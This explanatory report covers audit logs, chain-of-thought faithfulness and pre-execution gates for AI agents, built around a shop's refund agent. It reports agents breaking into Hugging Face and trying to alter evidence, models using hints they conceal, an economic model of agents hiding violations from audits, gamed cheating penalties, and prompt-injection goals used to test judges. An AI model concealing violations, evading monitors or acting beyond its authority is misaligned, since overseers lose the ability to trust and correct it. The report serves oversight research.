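Their system, AgentScope, converts the trace into a graph of reasoning and action steps. Language models then check the steps for ten kinds of failure, such as using the wrong context or stopping too early, and the system picks the failure that best explains the bad outcome. It found the faulty step in 25.40% to 77.78% of 126 traces from automatically generated agent systems, 22.41% to 34.48% of 58 traces from hand-built systems, and 28.38% to 54.13% of traces in a new dataset of runs into which the researchers had inserted faults. They tested models that are now a year or more old, so newer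 ones may do better.

It isn't always clear which step counts as the failure. The older dataset usually marks the first possible mistake. An agent may correct an early mistake, so the new dataset marks a fault that made the task fail. All these runs were also known to have failed, whereas after a silent failure such as the lamp refund, nobody has a reason to open the trace.

Reading traces also gets expensive. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes how METR, an AI evaluation organisation, independently investigated a July 2026 incident in which agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, often millions of tokens long. The investigators spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to analyse the evidence and were still unsure whether the models' findings were right.

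Decisions are even harder to reconstruct in systems with several agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the planning behind a decision may be spread across many agents, so no single log contains the full chain of reasoning, even if every agent's actions are logged.

### Replaying and rerunning a decision

If the gate refuses a refund, an auditor can check the decision by rerunning the code. It must produce the same result when given the logged request, the stored data from that moment and the policy then in force. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues state this as a formal property of their system, and they record a hash of the policy with each decision so that an auditor can find the right version. Without the hash, if the shop raised its order cap from $150 to $200 in May, an auditor could apply the new cap to a $180 refund refused in April and wrongly conclude that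 the gate was faulty.

Replaying a model's decision is different from rerunning the model. In a replay, the software passes the recorded tool call through the schema check and the gate again. This can confirm that the gate correctly allowed a $120 refund with the code "transit damage", but it doesn't test the model's judgment.

In a rerun, the model gets the same message and photo and decides again. It may give a different answer for the numerical reasons discussed earlier, and the provider may have retired that version of the model, so a different answer doesn't show that the log is false. If the model finds transit damage in 11 of 20 reruns, the photo is a doubtful case, but the shop still doesn't know why the model made its original decision.

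### Do the stated reasons explain the decision?

Many models write out a series of reasoning steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The shop could store this text with each refund, but the text would explain the decision only if it were faithful, meaning that it reflected the reasoning that produced the answer.

A model's written reasoning often doesn't reflect how it reached its answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers put a hint in the prompt, and models frequently used the hint without mentioning it in their reasoning. It also cites evidence that models can keep writing reasoning long after they have settled on an answer. But reasoning tends to be more faithful when the model needs it to get the answer right.

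Models can now solve harder problems without written reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested this with maths problems. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for models tested earlier was about six minutes. A person can tell in a few seconds whether a suitcase is damaged, so a capable model can probably do it without written reasoning, and the reasons it gives may have played no part in its decision.

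*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports from AISI's testing that many of the properties that let people monitor models are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. This affects investigations as well as live monitoring, since AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) counts understanding an incident after it happens as part of oversight.

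*Position* (2026) describes a method for testing a model's stated reasons. It changes the input factors that the model called decisive and checks whether the model's behaviour changes as its reasoning implies. If the refund agent wrote that a deep crack proved transit damage, the shop could remove the crack from the photo and rerun the case several times to allow for random variation. If the agent still found transit damage, the crack was probably not decisive. The test could expose a false reason, but passing it would not prove that the agent had stated all its reasons.

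A good score in one setting also would not necessarily carry over to another. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (2026) reports that faithfulness depends on where and how a prompt gives a cue about the user's preferences. Buyers also have little published evidence to consult. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) finds that no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some results, but they measure and report faithfulness differently.

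Stored reasoning is still useful as a lead. If the agent wrote that the lamp was the damaged item, an auditor could check that claim against the customer's message and the order record.

### When more audits lead to better-hidden violations

A log deters misconduct only if someone examines it, and examining it more often can have a perverse effect. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) analyses this in an economic model. An agent chooses between an authorised and an unauthorised action, and it can spend effort hiding a violation. The agent's provider audits at random and sets the penalty in the agent's training objective.

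In this model, more auditing deters some violations, but agents that still violate hide their actions more thoroughly, so the proportion caught can fall. For example, if audits cover 10% of runs and detect half the violations in those runs, they catch 5% of all violations. If the provider doubles coverage to 20%, but better concealment cuts the detection rate to 20%, audits catch only 4% of the remaining violations. The total number of violations may fall, but the harm from each one can also rise.

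The condition for deterrence explains why records must survive. Let p be the probability of an audit, d the probability that an audit detects the violation despite concealment, S the penalty and g the agent's gain after paying the cost of concealment. The agent has no incentive to violate if:

p × d × S ≥ g

If the gain is 10 points of training reward, d is 0.5 and S is 1,000, auditing 2% of runs is enough. A larger penalty would allow even rarer audits. But if the agent can erase the evidence by giving up 2 points, d is 0 and it still gains 8 points, whatever the audit rate or penalty. The provider would have to protect the evidence, make concealment take away more points, or reduce the gain from violations, for instance by giving the agent credit for stopping when it has no authorised way to finish the task.

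Rare audits also depend on the agent not knowing in advance which runs the provider will audit. If the agent can find out by spending effort or resources, raising the penalty can't reduce the required audit rate below a certain minimum.

Gans and Holden did not test this theory experimentally, but they apply it to the Hugging Face incident. They find that the evidence of the main violation survived the attempts to alter it. The penalty was too weak, because the agents expected at worst to lose credit for the task, and they had no credit to lose on a task they could not solve legitimately.

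The result doesn't imply that the shop should audit its refund agent less. The model assumes an agent that knows it is breaking a rule and weighs the consequences. An agent that mistakes wear for transit damage has nothing to hide, so more audits would find more of its mistakes. Concealment becomes a risk if the shop or its provider then trains the agent by penalising each mistake an audit finds. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) shows in another theoretical model that penalising detected cheating can select for concealed cheating, particularly on tasks the system isn't confident it can solve. Rewarding honest reports that a task cannot be solved does not always have this effect. For the refund agent, such a reward would mean giving credit for a justified "cannot tell".

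### What the EU AI Act requires

Under Article 12(1) of the EU AI Act, providers must build high-risk AI systems so that they can log events automatically for as long as they exist. Zhao, citing the Official Journal, reports that under a July 2026 amendment the duty applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as assessing people's creditworthiness, and from 2 August 2028 to products covered by the EU product-safety laws listed in Annex I.

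Zhao points out that Article 12 does not say which records would settle a claim about an agent, or who should write them. A company could therefore keep the required logs and still be unable to show that a person approved every payment. An ordinary shop's refund agent is probably not a high-risk system, in which case Article 12 would not apply and the shop would have to decide what to record.

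## Which rules can a check before execution enforce at all?

A log can reveal a violation only afterwards, so stopping one before it takes effect requires a gate. But a gate can't enforce some rules, however well it is programmed, because its decision can depend only on past events and the proposed action, not on how the task turns out.

### Safety properties

A rule is a safety property if every violation can be identified at some finite point and nothing afterward can undo it. "Safety" here is a technical term unrelated to danger. "Never refund more than $200 on one order" is a safety property because a specific payment takes the total past $200. "Every customer with a genuine claim eventually gets a refund" is not a safety property because no finite record can prove a violation. The shop could still pay tomorrow, however long a customer has waited.

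Schneider (2000) proved in *Enforceable Security Policies* that execution monitors can enforce only safety properties. An execution monitor follows a program's steps and halts the program if the next step would break a rule. Firewalls and Anderson's reference monitor are examples. A monitor has no information about the program's future steps or about what the program would have done in other circumstances, so it has to accept or reject a run based on the steps taken so far.

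One of Schneider's examples is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The monitor needs only two states. It starts in "no file read", where the program may do anything. The first read moves it to "file read", where it halts any attempt to send.

A check before execution can't enforce some rules because they concern more than one run. Suppose the shop doesn't want its refund decisions to depend on the customer's postcode. A single refusal can't show whether the agent followed this rule, because that depends on what it would have decided for the same claim from another postcode. Schneider makes this argument about information flow, meaning what someone can infer about one value from another. The check can sometimes enforce a stricter rule instead. For example, it could block every lookup that returns a postcode, though the agent then couldn't verify a delivery address.

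Some safety properties are unenforceable too. "Answer every claim within 48 hours" is a safety property, since a violation is apparent once the 48 hours end, but a monitor can't stop time from passing. Schneider points out that a monitor can enforce a limit on execution steps, by halting the program before it takes too many. That wouldn't help the shop much, because halting the agent leaves the customer without an answer.

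### Soundness and transparency

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) adapts this theory to agents that call tools. An agent's payment may be irreversible, and some rules depend on questions that only a fallible judge can answer. Before an action runs, Ray's gate receives the proposed action, the actions that have already taken effect and a fixed set of supplied facts. The gate then allows the action, blocks it or substitutes another. Blocking cannot break a safety property, because a blocked action has no outside effect.

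Ray sets two requirements for a gate:

- It is sound if the actions that take effect never break the rule, whatever the agent proposes.
- It is transparent if it lets every action through unchanged as long as the agent's proposals comply with the rule.

Ray calls a gate effective if it is both sound and transparent. A gate needs both properties to be useful, because it could be sound by blocking everything or transparent by allowing everything.

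An effective gate exists if and only if the rule is a safety property and the gate can recognise, from the record and the supplied facts, which histories are still acceptable (Theorem 1 in the paper). Such a gate is straightforward to build. Before each action, it adds the proposal to the history, checks whether the result is acceptable, and blocks the action if it isn't.

A gate can enforce only safety properties. If a rule is not a safety property, some endless sequence of actions breaks it even though every finite beginning of that sequence could still be continued in a way that complies. If the agent proposes this sequence one action at a time, then at each step the history so far, including the proposed action, is also the beginning of a compliant sequence. The gate has no way to distinguish the two, so to be transparent it must allow the action. The whole forbidden sequence therefore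 gets through, which means the gate isn't sound.

Ray also shows that a gate that makes random choices still can't enforce anything beyond safety properties, and that substituting actions doesn't make any more rules enforceable. Substitution can still save work. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for a permitted call close to the one the gate refused. If an agent has spent 60 units of a 100-unit budget and proposes to spend 70 more, the search can offer 40, provided the task allows a smaller amount. A refund may not, because a customer owed $120 is not well served by a permitted payment of $80. The search found a provably permitted alternative for 88 of 252 recorded refusals caused by a call's arguments.

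### A cap, a revocation and a privacy rule

Ray's running example is an assistant that sends email and transfers money for a user under three rules.

**The cap.** Transfers to any one recipient must not exceed a daily limit. The gate keeps a running total for each recipient and day, much as the refund gate does for each order. If *spent* is the total so far, *v* is the proposed transfer and *c* is the limit, the gate allows the transfer when:

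spent + v ≤ c

With a limit of $500, one day might go like this:

| Proposed transfer | Recipient's total so far | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 to Ana | $0 | 300 ≤ 500 | Allow |
| $150 to Ben | $0 | 150 ≤ 500 | Allow |
| $250 to Ana | $300 | 550 > 500 | Block |
| $200 to Ana | $300 | 500 ≤ 500 | Allow |

The gate can enforce this rule exactly, as long as a trusted clock supplies the date. A running total would also stop the split payment in Forrester's first test.

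Once the user withdraws access, the assistant must send nothing further. To enforce this rule, the gate needs only one stored flag. Withdrawing access sets the flag, and the gate then blocks every later message.

**The privacy rule.** The assistant must never email personal data to anyone not on an approved list. Code can compare the recipient with the list, but it can't reliably detect personal data in a message. It might find a phone number and miss "the tenant upstairs who has just had surgery". Like the other two rules, this is a safety property, because any violation happens at the moment of sending. The gate could enforce it perfectly if it always had correct information about whether a message contained personal data. In practice the gate has to rely on a fallible judge, so Theorem 1 gives no guarantee.

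Enforcing a set of rules is sometimes easier than working out in advance whether it can ever block anything. The answer matters to whoever writes the rules, since a rule that never blocks anything is probably a mistake. Ray proves that no program can answer this question for every rule set if the rule language has two counters that can go up, go down and be tested for zero. Such a language can imitate any computer program, so the question is as hard as predicting whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. The question can be answered if counters only go up and the rules compare each one only with fixed numbers. Spending caps, quotas and revocations all fit within those limits.

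### Why no gate can ensure that every payment is confirmed

Suppose a rule requires that a confirmation eventually follow every payment. When the agent proposes a payment, a transparent gate must allow it, because the agent may still confirm and so comply with the rule. But if the agent never confirms, the money has already gone. Ray concludes that no gate acting before execution can enforce this rule.

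An edit automaton, a monitor that can hold actions back and release them later, can enforce a rule that requires a confirmation for each payment. It would keep the payment in a queue until the confirmation arrived. This works only if the payment can wait and the confirmation doesn't depend on the payment having gone through. A receipt from the payee wouldn't work, because the payee issues it only after being paid.

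A designer can often replace such a rule with a similar one that is enforceable. For example, "No new payment while an earlier one is unconfirmed" is a safety property, and a gate can check it with one flag. This rule limits the damage to one unconfirmed payment, but it can't make the agent send the missing confirmation.

### When the gate depends on a judge

For the privacy rule, a judge scores each message, and the gate blocks messages that score at or above a threshold. The gate can err by allowing a violation (a miss) or by blocking a compliant message (a false block). Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false blocks.

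Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions and 100 of them are violations. The judge misses 10% of the violations and wrongly flags 5% of the 9,900 allowed actions.

| | Violations | Compliant actions |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 90 | 495 |
| Allowed | 10 | 9,405 |

The gate stops 585 actions, but only 15% of them are violations, because compliant actions are so much more common. A stricter threshold might miss only 2% of violations and wrongly block 20% of compliant actions. Two violations would then get through instead of ten, but the gate would wrongly block 1,485 more actions. This tradeoff is worthwhile only if a missed violation does more than about 186 times as much harm as a false block. That could be true for an agent that can delete a production database, but hardly for one that issues $120 refunds.

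Errors also accumulate over a task. If 1% of proposals are violations and the judge misses 10% of those, one proposal in 1,000 is a violation that gets through. Over 20 independent steps, the chance that at least one violation gets through is 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2%.

Each permitted miss rate has a lowest possible rate of false blocks, and Ray calls the curve of these minimums the frontier. The result comes from a 1933 theorem by the statisticians Neyman and Pearson. The best rule calculates how many times more likely the available evidence would be if the action were a violation than if it were compliant, and blocks the actions with the highest ratios.

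No wrapper around the judge can beat the frontier if it uses the same information, because the frontier is the best result any rule can achieve with that information. For a refund, the information might be the customer's message, the photo and the order record. Rewording the prompt or taking a vote among five models produces another rule that uses the same information, so it may bring a mediocre judge closer to the frontier but not past it. To move the frontier, the shop needs new evidence, such as an inspection of the suitcase. That improves the best possible rule, but a particular model may do worse when it has more to read.

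### A certificate that may amount to blocking everything

Nobody knows the frontier for a real judge, but Ray shows how to choose a threshold that provably limits misses. The method is a form of conformal calibration, which uses the ranking of past scores to bound future errors.

The shop first collects *n* actions it knows were violations and has the judge score them. It picks *δ*, the highest acceptable chance that a task contains a missed violation, and *H*, the maximum number of steps in a task. It then calculates (n + 1) × δ / H and rounds down. If the result is 10, the threshold is the tenth-lowest score among the known violations.

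For example, suppose the shop has 99 known bad refunds, accepts a 10% chance of a miss, and makes one refund decision per task. The calculation gives 100 × 0.10 = 10. If the next bad refund resembles the earlier ones, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in a ranking with them, so the chance that it scores below the tenth-lowest of the 99 known scores is 10%.

If the result rounds down to zero, only a threshold that blocks every action can guarantee the target. With 15 known violations and a target of 5%, the result is 16 × 0.05 = 0.8, which rounds down to zero, so the gate has to block everything. For tasks of 20 steps with the same target, the shop would need at least 399 known violations to avoid this. Calibrating on whole tasks rather than single steps removes the division by *H*, the number of steps, but requires a representative collection of whole tasks.

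The certificate is a proved bound on an error rate rather than a guarantee, and it depends on two assumptions. Future violations must resemble the ones used for calibration, so a new product line such as refurbished suitcases could invalidate it. Someone must also have labelled the earlier violations correctly, and silent failures make those violations hard to find. The certificate does not limit false blocks. The 10% is an average over possible calibration samples and future tasks, so an unlucky sample can produce a threshold that misses more.

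### Testing 23 judges

Ray had 23 language models and dedicated safety classifiers score the same 132 instructions from AgentDojo, a benchmark for tool-using agents. Of these, 97 were ordinary user requests and 35 were goals an attacker might try to give the agent, which counted as violations.

AUC, a common measure of a judge's quality, is the probability that the judge scores a randomly chosen violation above a randomly chosen compliant item. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The judges' AUCs ranged from 0.660 to 0.858, and larger models were not consistently better. Averaging the scores of three judges gave an AUC of 0.839, compared with 0.814 for the best of the three.

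Ray then calibrated each judge on half of the items and tested it on the other half, repeating this with 500 different splits. With a target of 5% misses, all 23 thresholds blocked everything, because half of the 35 violations is too few to calibrate a threshold for that target. With a target of 10%, a gate based on Gemma-2-9B missed 1.0% of violations but blocked 78% of ordinary requests. At this target, the threshold was the lowest score that any calibration violation had received, so one violation that looked harmless was enough to make the gate very strict. With a target of 20%, the same judge missed 13.8% of violations, but the upper confidence limit was 26.4%, so the result doesn't establish that the judge met the target.

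A well-designed system would probably do better than these figures suggest. The judges read short instructions without the surrounding conversation or tool calls, and some of the attackers' goals look innocent out of context. On a separate set of 60 labelled tool calls, a 7-billion-parameter model reached an AUC of 0.98. With a 10% target, it missed 6.4% of violations and blocked 3% of compliant actions. A buyer therefore can't infer much from a judge's score on somebody else's violations. Ray recommends specifying the error rates that matter, such as at most 5% missed with at most 10% wrongly blocked, because two judges with the same AUC can differ in those rates.

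### Blocking changes what the agent does next

The calculations above treat the agent's proposals as fixed, but an agent may react to a refusal. If the gate blocks a $180 refund, the agent might ask a person for approval or offer $180 in store credit that nobody has authorised.

Ray illustrates the problem with two imaginary systems that behave identically without a gate and have equally good judges. When the gate blocks an action, one system stops and the other proposes a new violation. Recordings made without the gate would look the same for both, so a company can't predict the gate's performance from them alone and has to run the agent with the gate switched on.

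When Ray did this for 389 pairs of tasks in which an attacker tried to redirect the agent, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and five succeeded only with it. The gate helped overall, but it also led the agent to take some harmful actions it would otherwise have avoided. In a larger set of runs, the same gate blocked 78% of all calls, and the agent's success rate on its assigned tasks fell from 25.4% to 18.0%.

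A gate that remembers its earlier blocks can wrongly block fewer compliant proposals. In a small two-step model where Ray could calculate every outcome, the best gate with a full memory wrongly blocked an average of 0.55 compliant proposals per task, compared with 1.14 for a gate with one fixed threshold at the same level of risk.

### Rules about whole sequences

Many rules that look difficult only require the gate to keep a record. Ordinary access control considers who is acting and what type of action they propose. Kaptein and colleagues treat it as a special case of a policy function with four inputs:

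π(A, P, s*, Σ)

Here *A* is the agent, *P* is the path it has taken so far, *s\** is the step it proposes, and *Σ* is a record shared by all the organisation's agents. The result, from 0 to 1, is the probability of a violation. The paper's example is an agent that reads a database and then sends an email outside the company, two steps that may each be harmless alone.

The shop could use each of the inputs:

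| Rule | What the gate needs besides the proposed call |
|---|---|
| Only the support agent may issue refunds | The agent's identity |
| An eligibility check must come before a refund | The earlier steps in this task |
| No refund if the claim already led to a replacement | The record of the claim |
| At most one message a day to each customer | A record shared by all agents |

The last rule would stop the repeated contacts in Forrester's third test. The gate can store a few running values, such as whether an approval has occurred, instead of rereading the whole history each time.

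Kaptein and colleagues' framework is conceptual, and they list the calibration of its probabilities as an open problem. For example, one policy rates an external message by dividing the highest sensitivity level of the data the agent has read by the maximum level. If the agent has read level 3 data and the maximum is 4, the message gets a violation probability of 0.75, but nobody has measured whether 75% of such messages are violations.

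The order of events doesn't always show which ones are related. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, which records a graph of messages, tool calls and results, with links from each event to the earlier ones that may have influenced it. Its rules are in Datalog, a logic language for databases, and can follow these links through any number of steps.

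FORGE was tested on a system of five agents that assesses whether a type of drug is associated with a health outcome. An agent needs a supervisor's approval before it queries official drug labels, and approval given to one session doesn't carry over to another. A simple log might show an approval followed by a query without showing that they belonged to different sessions. Without FORGE, the agents made 40 unauthorised queries in 15 runs. With it, they made none. All 15 answers were correct in both conditions.

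In simulated customer service, FORGE raised the average success rate of three models from 74.7% to 81.5% for an airline and from 86.3% to 87.4% for a retailer. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) also finds that gates can improve task success as well as prevent harm.

FORGE's guarantee assumes complete mediation and accurate facts, but some of the facts are less reliable than the logic that uses them. For example, one airline rule blocks booking a flight with checked bags unless the user asked for them. The monitor applies this rule exactly, but software first has to infer from the conversation whether the user asked. If the software misreads the conversation, the monitor can block a booking it should allow or allow one it should block. Similarly, the graph can show that the agent looked at a photo before paying, but not that it judged the photo correctly.

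Missing facts are another hazard. Datalog treats a fact as false if it can't derive it, so a rule that blocks refunds on final-sale items would not apply if the record marking an item as final sale were missing. Sankar and colleagues' LEANGUARD treats missing or malformed data as an error and refuses the action, in keeping with the principle of fail-safe defaults.

Translating a rule into code can also change it. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) encodes a retailer's policy that refunds may go only to the original payment method or to an existing gift card in the customer's account. The code checks whether the payment method matches the original or has "gift_card" in its name. On its own, this check would accept a gift card belonging to somebody else. A proof that the gate follows the code would not reveal that the code differs from the policy.

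### Where a good decision fits

"Refund only suitcases damaged in transit" is a safety property because any violation happens at the moment of payment. But the shop's gate lacks the information to enforce it, since claims for a worn suitcase and a cracked one can produce the same call. The gate has to treat identical inputs identically, so it must either allow the refund for the worn suitcase or block the refund for the cracked one.

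The rule becomes enforceable if someone supplies the verdict. Suppose a warehouse inspector examines each returned suitcase and records either "transit damage" or "wear". The gate can then ensure on every run that no refund goes out without a verdict of transit damage. But the verdict may be wrong, as with Agenra's approvals. If a second model supplies it, the shop again gets misses and false blocks. If the refund agent supplies it, the gate only enforces the agent's own judgment, as it does with the reason code.

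Agents can still fail at their tasks when they follow every enforced rule. Kamath and colleagues' system raised the conformity of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 with the written rules to 100%, yet the agents completed only 75.2% and 70.6% of their tasks. Those rates were a few points higher than without the system, but on average the agents still failed more than a quarter of their tasks without breaking a rule.

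Sankar and colleagues found something similar with five Qwen models. Without LEANGUARD, the agents executed at least 33 calls that the formal policy forbade, and with it they executed none. The formal policy covered only the parts of the written policy that a check on tool calls could enforce. A model judge given the full written policy still reported a violation in 5.6% to 6.5% of guarded runs, compared with 9.7% of unguarded runs. These rates are approximate because the judge was fallible and was one of the models under test.

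No current system reliably closes the gap between the safety of single actions and the safety of whole tasks at scale, according to the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026). Sistla and colleagues hold that no formal guardrail, including their own verified monitor, can prevent harm that lies purely in the meaning of an action without also giving up useful work.

A good refund decision also includes paying the customers who deserve it. This is a duty to act, like the duty to confirm every payment, and a gate that can only refuse actions can't make the agent pay. Setting a deadline doesn't help, because the gate can't stop the deadline from passing. The shop could have a scheduled program pass any claim still open after 48 hours to a member of staff. That program would have to run without waiting for the agent to propose an action, and it would miss any genuine claim the agent had already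 rejected and closed.

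## How many bad decisions can written rules catch?

A rule is state-decidable if code can check it using only the call's arguments and the stored data, as with the shop's $200 cap. How much gates help depends on how many of the agent's bad decisions break such rules.

### Four gates for an airline

*Reason Less, Verify More* measured the effect of four gates on the airline tasks in τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer service conversations. The agent has a written policy to follow, but the airline's tools accept any well-formed call. The cancellation tool, for example, checks that the reservation exists and then cancels it, even if the policy forbids this for the customer's fare.

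The agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, and attempted each of 50 tasks five times. It succeeded in 29.6% of the 250 trials. In 78% of the failures, the final database was wrong even though no tool had returned an error.

The researchers then added four gates that check each proposed call against the current database and give the agent a reason for any rejection. They block:

- cancellations that break the policy's conditions on fare, timing, insurance and flights already flown
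- baggage changes that remove bags or misprice free ones
- changes to the number of passengers
- changes to a record that the agent has not read during the session

With the gates on, the agent succeeded in 42.0% of trials, 12.4 percentage points more than without them. When the researchers repeated the comparison with new random seeds and three times as many trials, the gain was 12.3 points, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But they used the same 50 tasks to choose the gates and to test them, so the gain might be smaller on new tasks. The gain was 30 points on eight tasks selected because they invite this sort of violation, so a demonstration on hand-picked cases can greatly exaggerate the benefit.

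The cancellation gate accounted for nearly all of the gates' effect. The researchers audited the gates' rejections across their runs and counted a rejection as correct if the benchmark's reference solution does not make the change either.

| Gate | Rejections | Correct | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | 161 | 161 | 100% |
| Read before changing | 90 | 70 | 78% |
| Baggage | 42 | 2 | 5% |
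| Passenger number | 9 | 9 | 100% |

The baggage gate is as deterministic as the others, but it blocked legitimate changes 40 times out of 42. A company therefore has to measure how often its gates are right, just as it would for a model.

The cancellation gate helped most when a customer gave false information to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents with the gates handled this task correctly in all 16 runs, while agents without them did so in at most one of 16, because the gate checks the booking record instead of relying on what the customer says.

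The gates are fail-open, so if a gate's own code crashes, the software logs the error and lets the call through. This prevents a bug in a gate from blocking honest customers, but it is the opposite of the fail-safe defaults that Saltzer and Schroeder recommend. A gate is therefore guaranteed to block every forbidden cancellation only if its rule is written correctly and its code runs without error. If a booking record lacked a date and the gate's code crashed as a result, a forbidden cancellation would go ahead. A refund gate should probably hold the payment if it crashes, since a customer can wait an hour more easily than the shop can recover the money.

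The researchers also tested gates on two benchmarks where they expected little benefit. In τ²-bench's retail tasks, the tools themselves already refuse many forbidden changes. Success was 62.5% without gates and 57.8% with them over 64 trials each, a difference that could be chance. Much of the drop came from a buggy gate that blocked corrected retries the tool would have accepted. On BFCL, a test of function calling, gates never fired in 200 entries, and success was 52.5% without them and 51.0% with them. If the shop can build its eligibility check into the refund tool, a separate gate for the same rule adds little.

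### What still failed

GPT-4o-mini still failed in 145 of the 250 trials (58%) with the gates on. The paper does not sort these failures by cause, but it separates the 26 tasks on which a gate rejected something in at least one trial from the 24 on which no gate did. Of the 145 failures, 58 were on the 24 tasks without rejections, so the agent produced a wrong result in those trials without doing anything the four gates recognise as a violation.

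The other 87 failures have mixed causes. On one task, the agent met repeated rejections and never found a permitted way to finish, so it failed all five times. Wrong rejections, such as those by the baggage gate, may have caused some failures. Only 83 trials contained a rejection, so at least four of these failures must have had another cause.

Before the researchers added the gates, about 137 of the agent's 176 failures were silent, yet the gates produced only 31 more successful trials. One reason could be that silent failures don't always break a rule. If the agent books a customer on the wrong flight, the database is wrong, but the booking tool returns no error and the booking breaks no rule that the gates check.

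With GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, the same gates raised success from 61.2% to 71.6%. The 95% confidence interval for this gain is 0.4 to 20.8 points, and the researchers did not replicate the result. With the gates on, GPT-5.2 failed in 71 trials (28.4%), and 41 of those failures (58%) were on tasks where no gate ever fired, compared with 40% for GPT-4o-mini. A better model may therefore fail less often, but with a larger share of failures that these rules cannot catch.

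Hong, She and colleagues (2026) enforced many more rules in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*. They built gates for every requirement in the airline policy that they judged code could enforce, then did the same for an in-car voice assistant. They also built 23 gates for an assistant that manages medical records. Without gates, GPT-5 broke at least one enforceable airline rule in 20% of runs. The gates prevented all such violations, but agents still failed more than a quarter of their tasks.

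| Agent and rules | Success without gates | Success with gates | Still failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, four airline gates | 29.6% | 42.0% | 58.0% |
| GPT-5.2, the same four gates | 61.2% | 71.6% | 28.4% |
| GPT-5, all enforceable airline rules | 68% | 70% | 30% |
| GPT-5, all enforceable in-car rules | 59% | 72% | 28% |
| GPT-5, 23 medical-record rules | 59% | 67% | 33% |

The set-ups differ between rows, so only results within the same row can be safely compared. GPT-5's two-point gain on the airline tasks amounts to one more task out of 50, which is no evidence of an improvement. The in-car gain is statistically significant.

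None of these experiments used the leading models of late 2026. In Hong and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o broke an enforceable airline rule in 52% of runs and GPT-5 in 20%, so newer models probably commit fewer violations for such gates to catch. In Shivakumar and colleagues' tests, recent Claude models completed as many tasks without a guard as with one. An airline would still want the cancellation gate, because even a good model may occasionally cancel a ticket it shouldn't.

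### How much of a policy can become code?

By Hong and colleagues' count, code can enforce 42 of 51 requirements in the airline policy, 17 of 18 in the in-car policy and 34 of 57 in the medical one, or 74% overall. Nearly all of these need only simple checks, such as comparing the name on a ticket with the customer's. The medical figure is the least certain, because a language model wrote that policy. Ten of the medical policy's enforceable rules also had no gate, because someone with medical knowledge would first have to list details such as the right dosage units for each drug.

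Code could not enforce four kinds of requirements. Some concern tone, such as staying neutral. Others forbid the agent from making things up. A third kind sets the order in which the agent should ask a customer for information. The rest need common sense. For example, the airline's agent must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, and someone has to judge what counts as asking.

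The 74% is a share of requirements, so it is a poor guide to the share of bad decisions that written rules would catch. The ban on invented information applies to every sentence the agent writes, while the limit of five passengers per booking rarely comes up. These policies were also unusually explicit. Of the 80 safety and security benchmarks that Hong and colleagues reviewed, 61% gave agents no requirements, and 24% gave only goals such as refusing "anything unsafe" without defining the term. A company with a policy that vague has to make it more precise before anyone can turn it into code.

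### Errors in translation

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) automates the slow work of turning a policy into gates. A language model reads each clause and proposes a rule, choosing a condition from a fixed list and naming the tools it should control. For "Basic economy flights cannot be modified", it proposed blocking the flight-change tool whenever the ticket is basic economy. The model does this five times, and the system keeps the rules proposed in a majority of runs. Ordinary code also checks whether each proposed rule can work, and the finished gates run without a model.

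Many of the proposed rules could not work as written. The checks found structural defects in 29 of 79 airline rules (37%) and 7 of 53 retail rules (13%). The retail policy requires agents to authenticate a customer at the start of a conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two tools that perform authentication, so no conversation could have started. For the airline policy, it required confirmation for eight tools that only read or calculate, so a customer would have had to approve a flight-status lookup. When Yu and colleagues switched off all the checks in a separate test, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not function.

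Some faulty rules pass these checks because they run without error but don't match the policy. A telecom policy said to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The model produced a rule that blocked payment requests when the bill was overdue, which is the only time an agent should send one. Yu and colleagues caught the error by replaying the rule on recorded conversations, where it would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs.

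The basic-economy rule also blocked customers from upgrading their cabin on the same flights, which the airline's policy allows. The replay did not flag this error, and the researchers' hand-written rules contained it too.

Other clauses never became rules. The system extracted rules from six of the airline policy's eight sections and eight of the retail policy's twelve. To measure what it missed, Yu and colleagues wrote a separate set of rules by hand and applied it to the recorded calls. For an agent based on Gemma 4, a small open model, adding the compiled gates reduced the share of data-changing calls that broke the hand-written rules from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the retailer. Of the 40 retail violations that got through, 21 broke two clauses that the compiler had not turned into rules.

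These percentages depend on how one reads a single clause. The airline requires an explicit "yes" before any change to a booking. If an agent announces two changes together and the customer says yes, that could permit both changes or only the first. On the strict reading, 66.3% of the ungated airline agent's changes were violations, compared with 36.8% on the lenient one. Whoever writes a gate builds in one reading, possibly without noticing the other.

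The gated airline agent made only three forbidden changes in 250 trials, but it failed 131 of the trials. The gate's 226 refusals may have caused some of these failures, although the agent succeeded more often with the gate (47.6%) than without it (39.2%).

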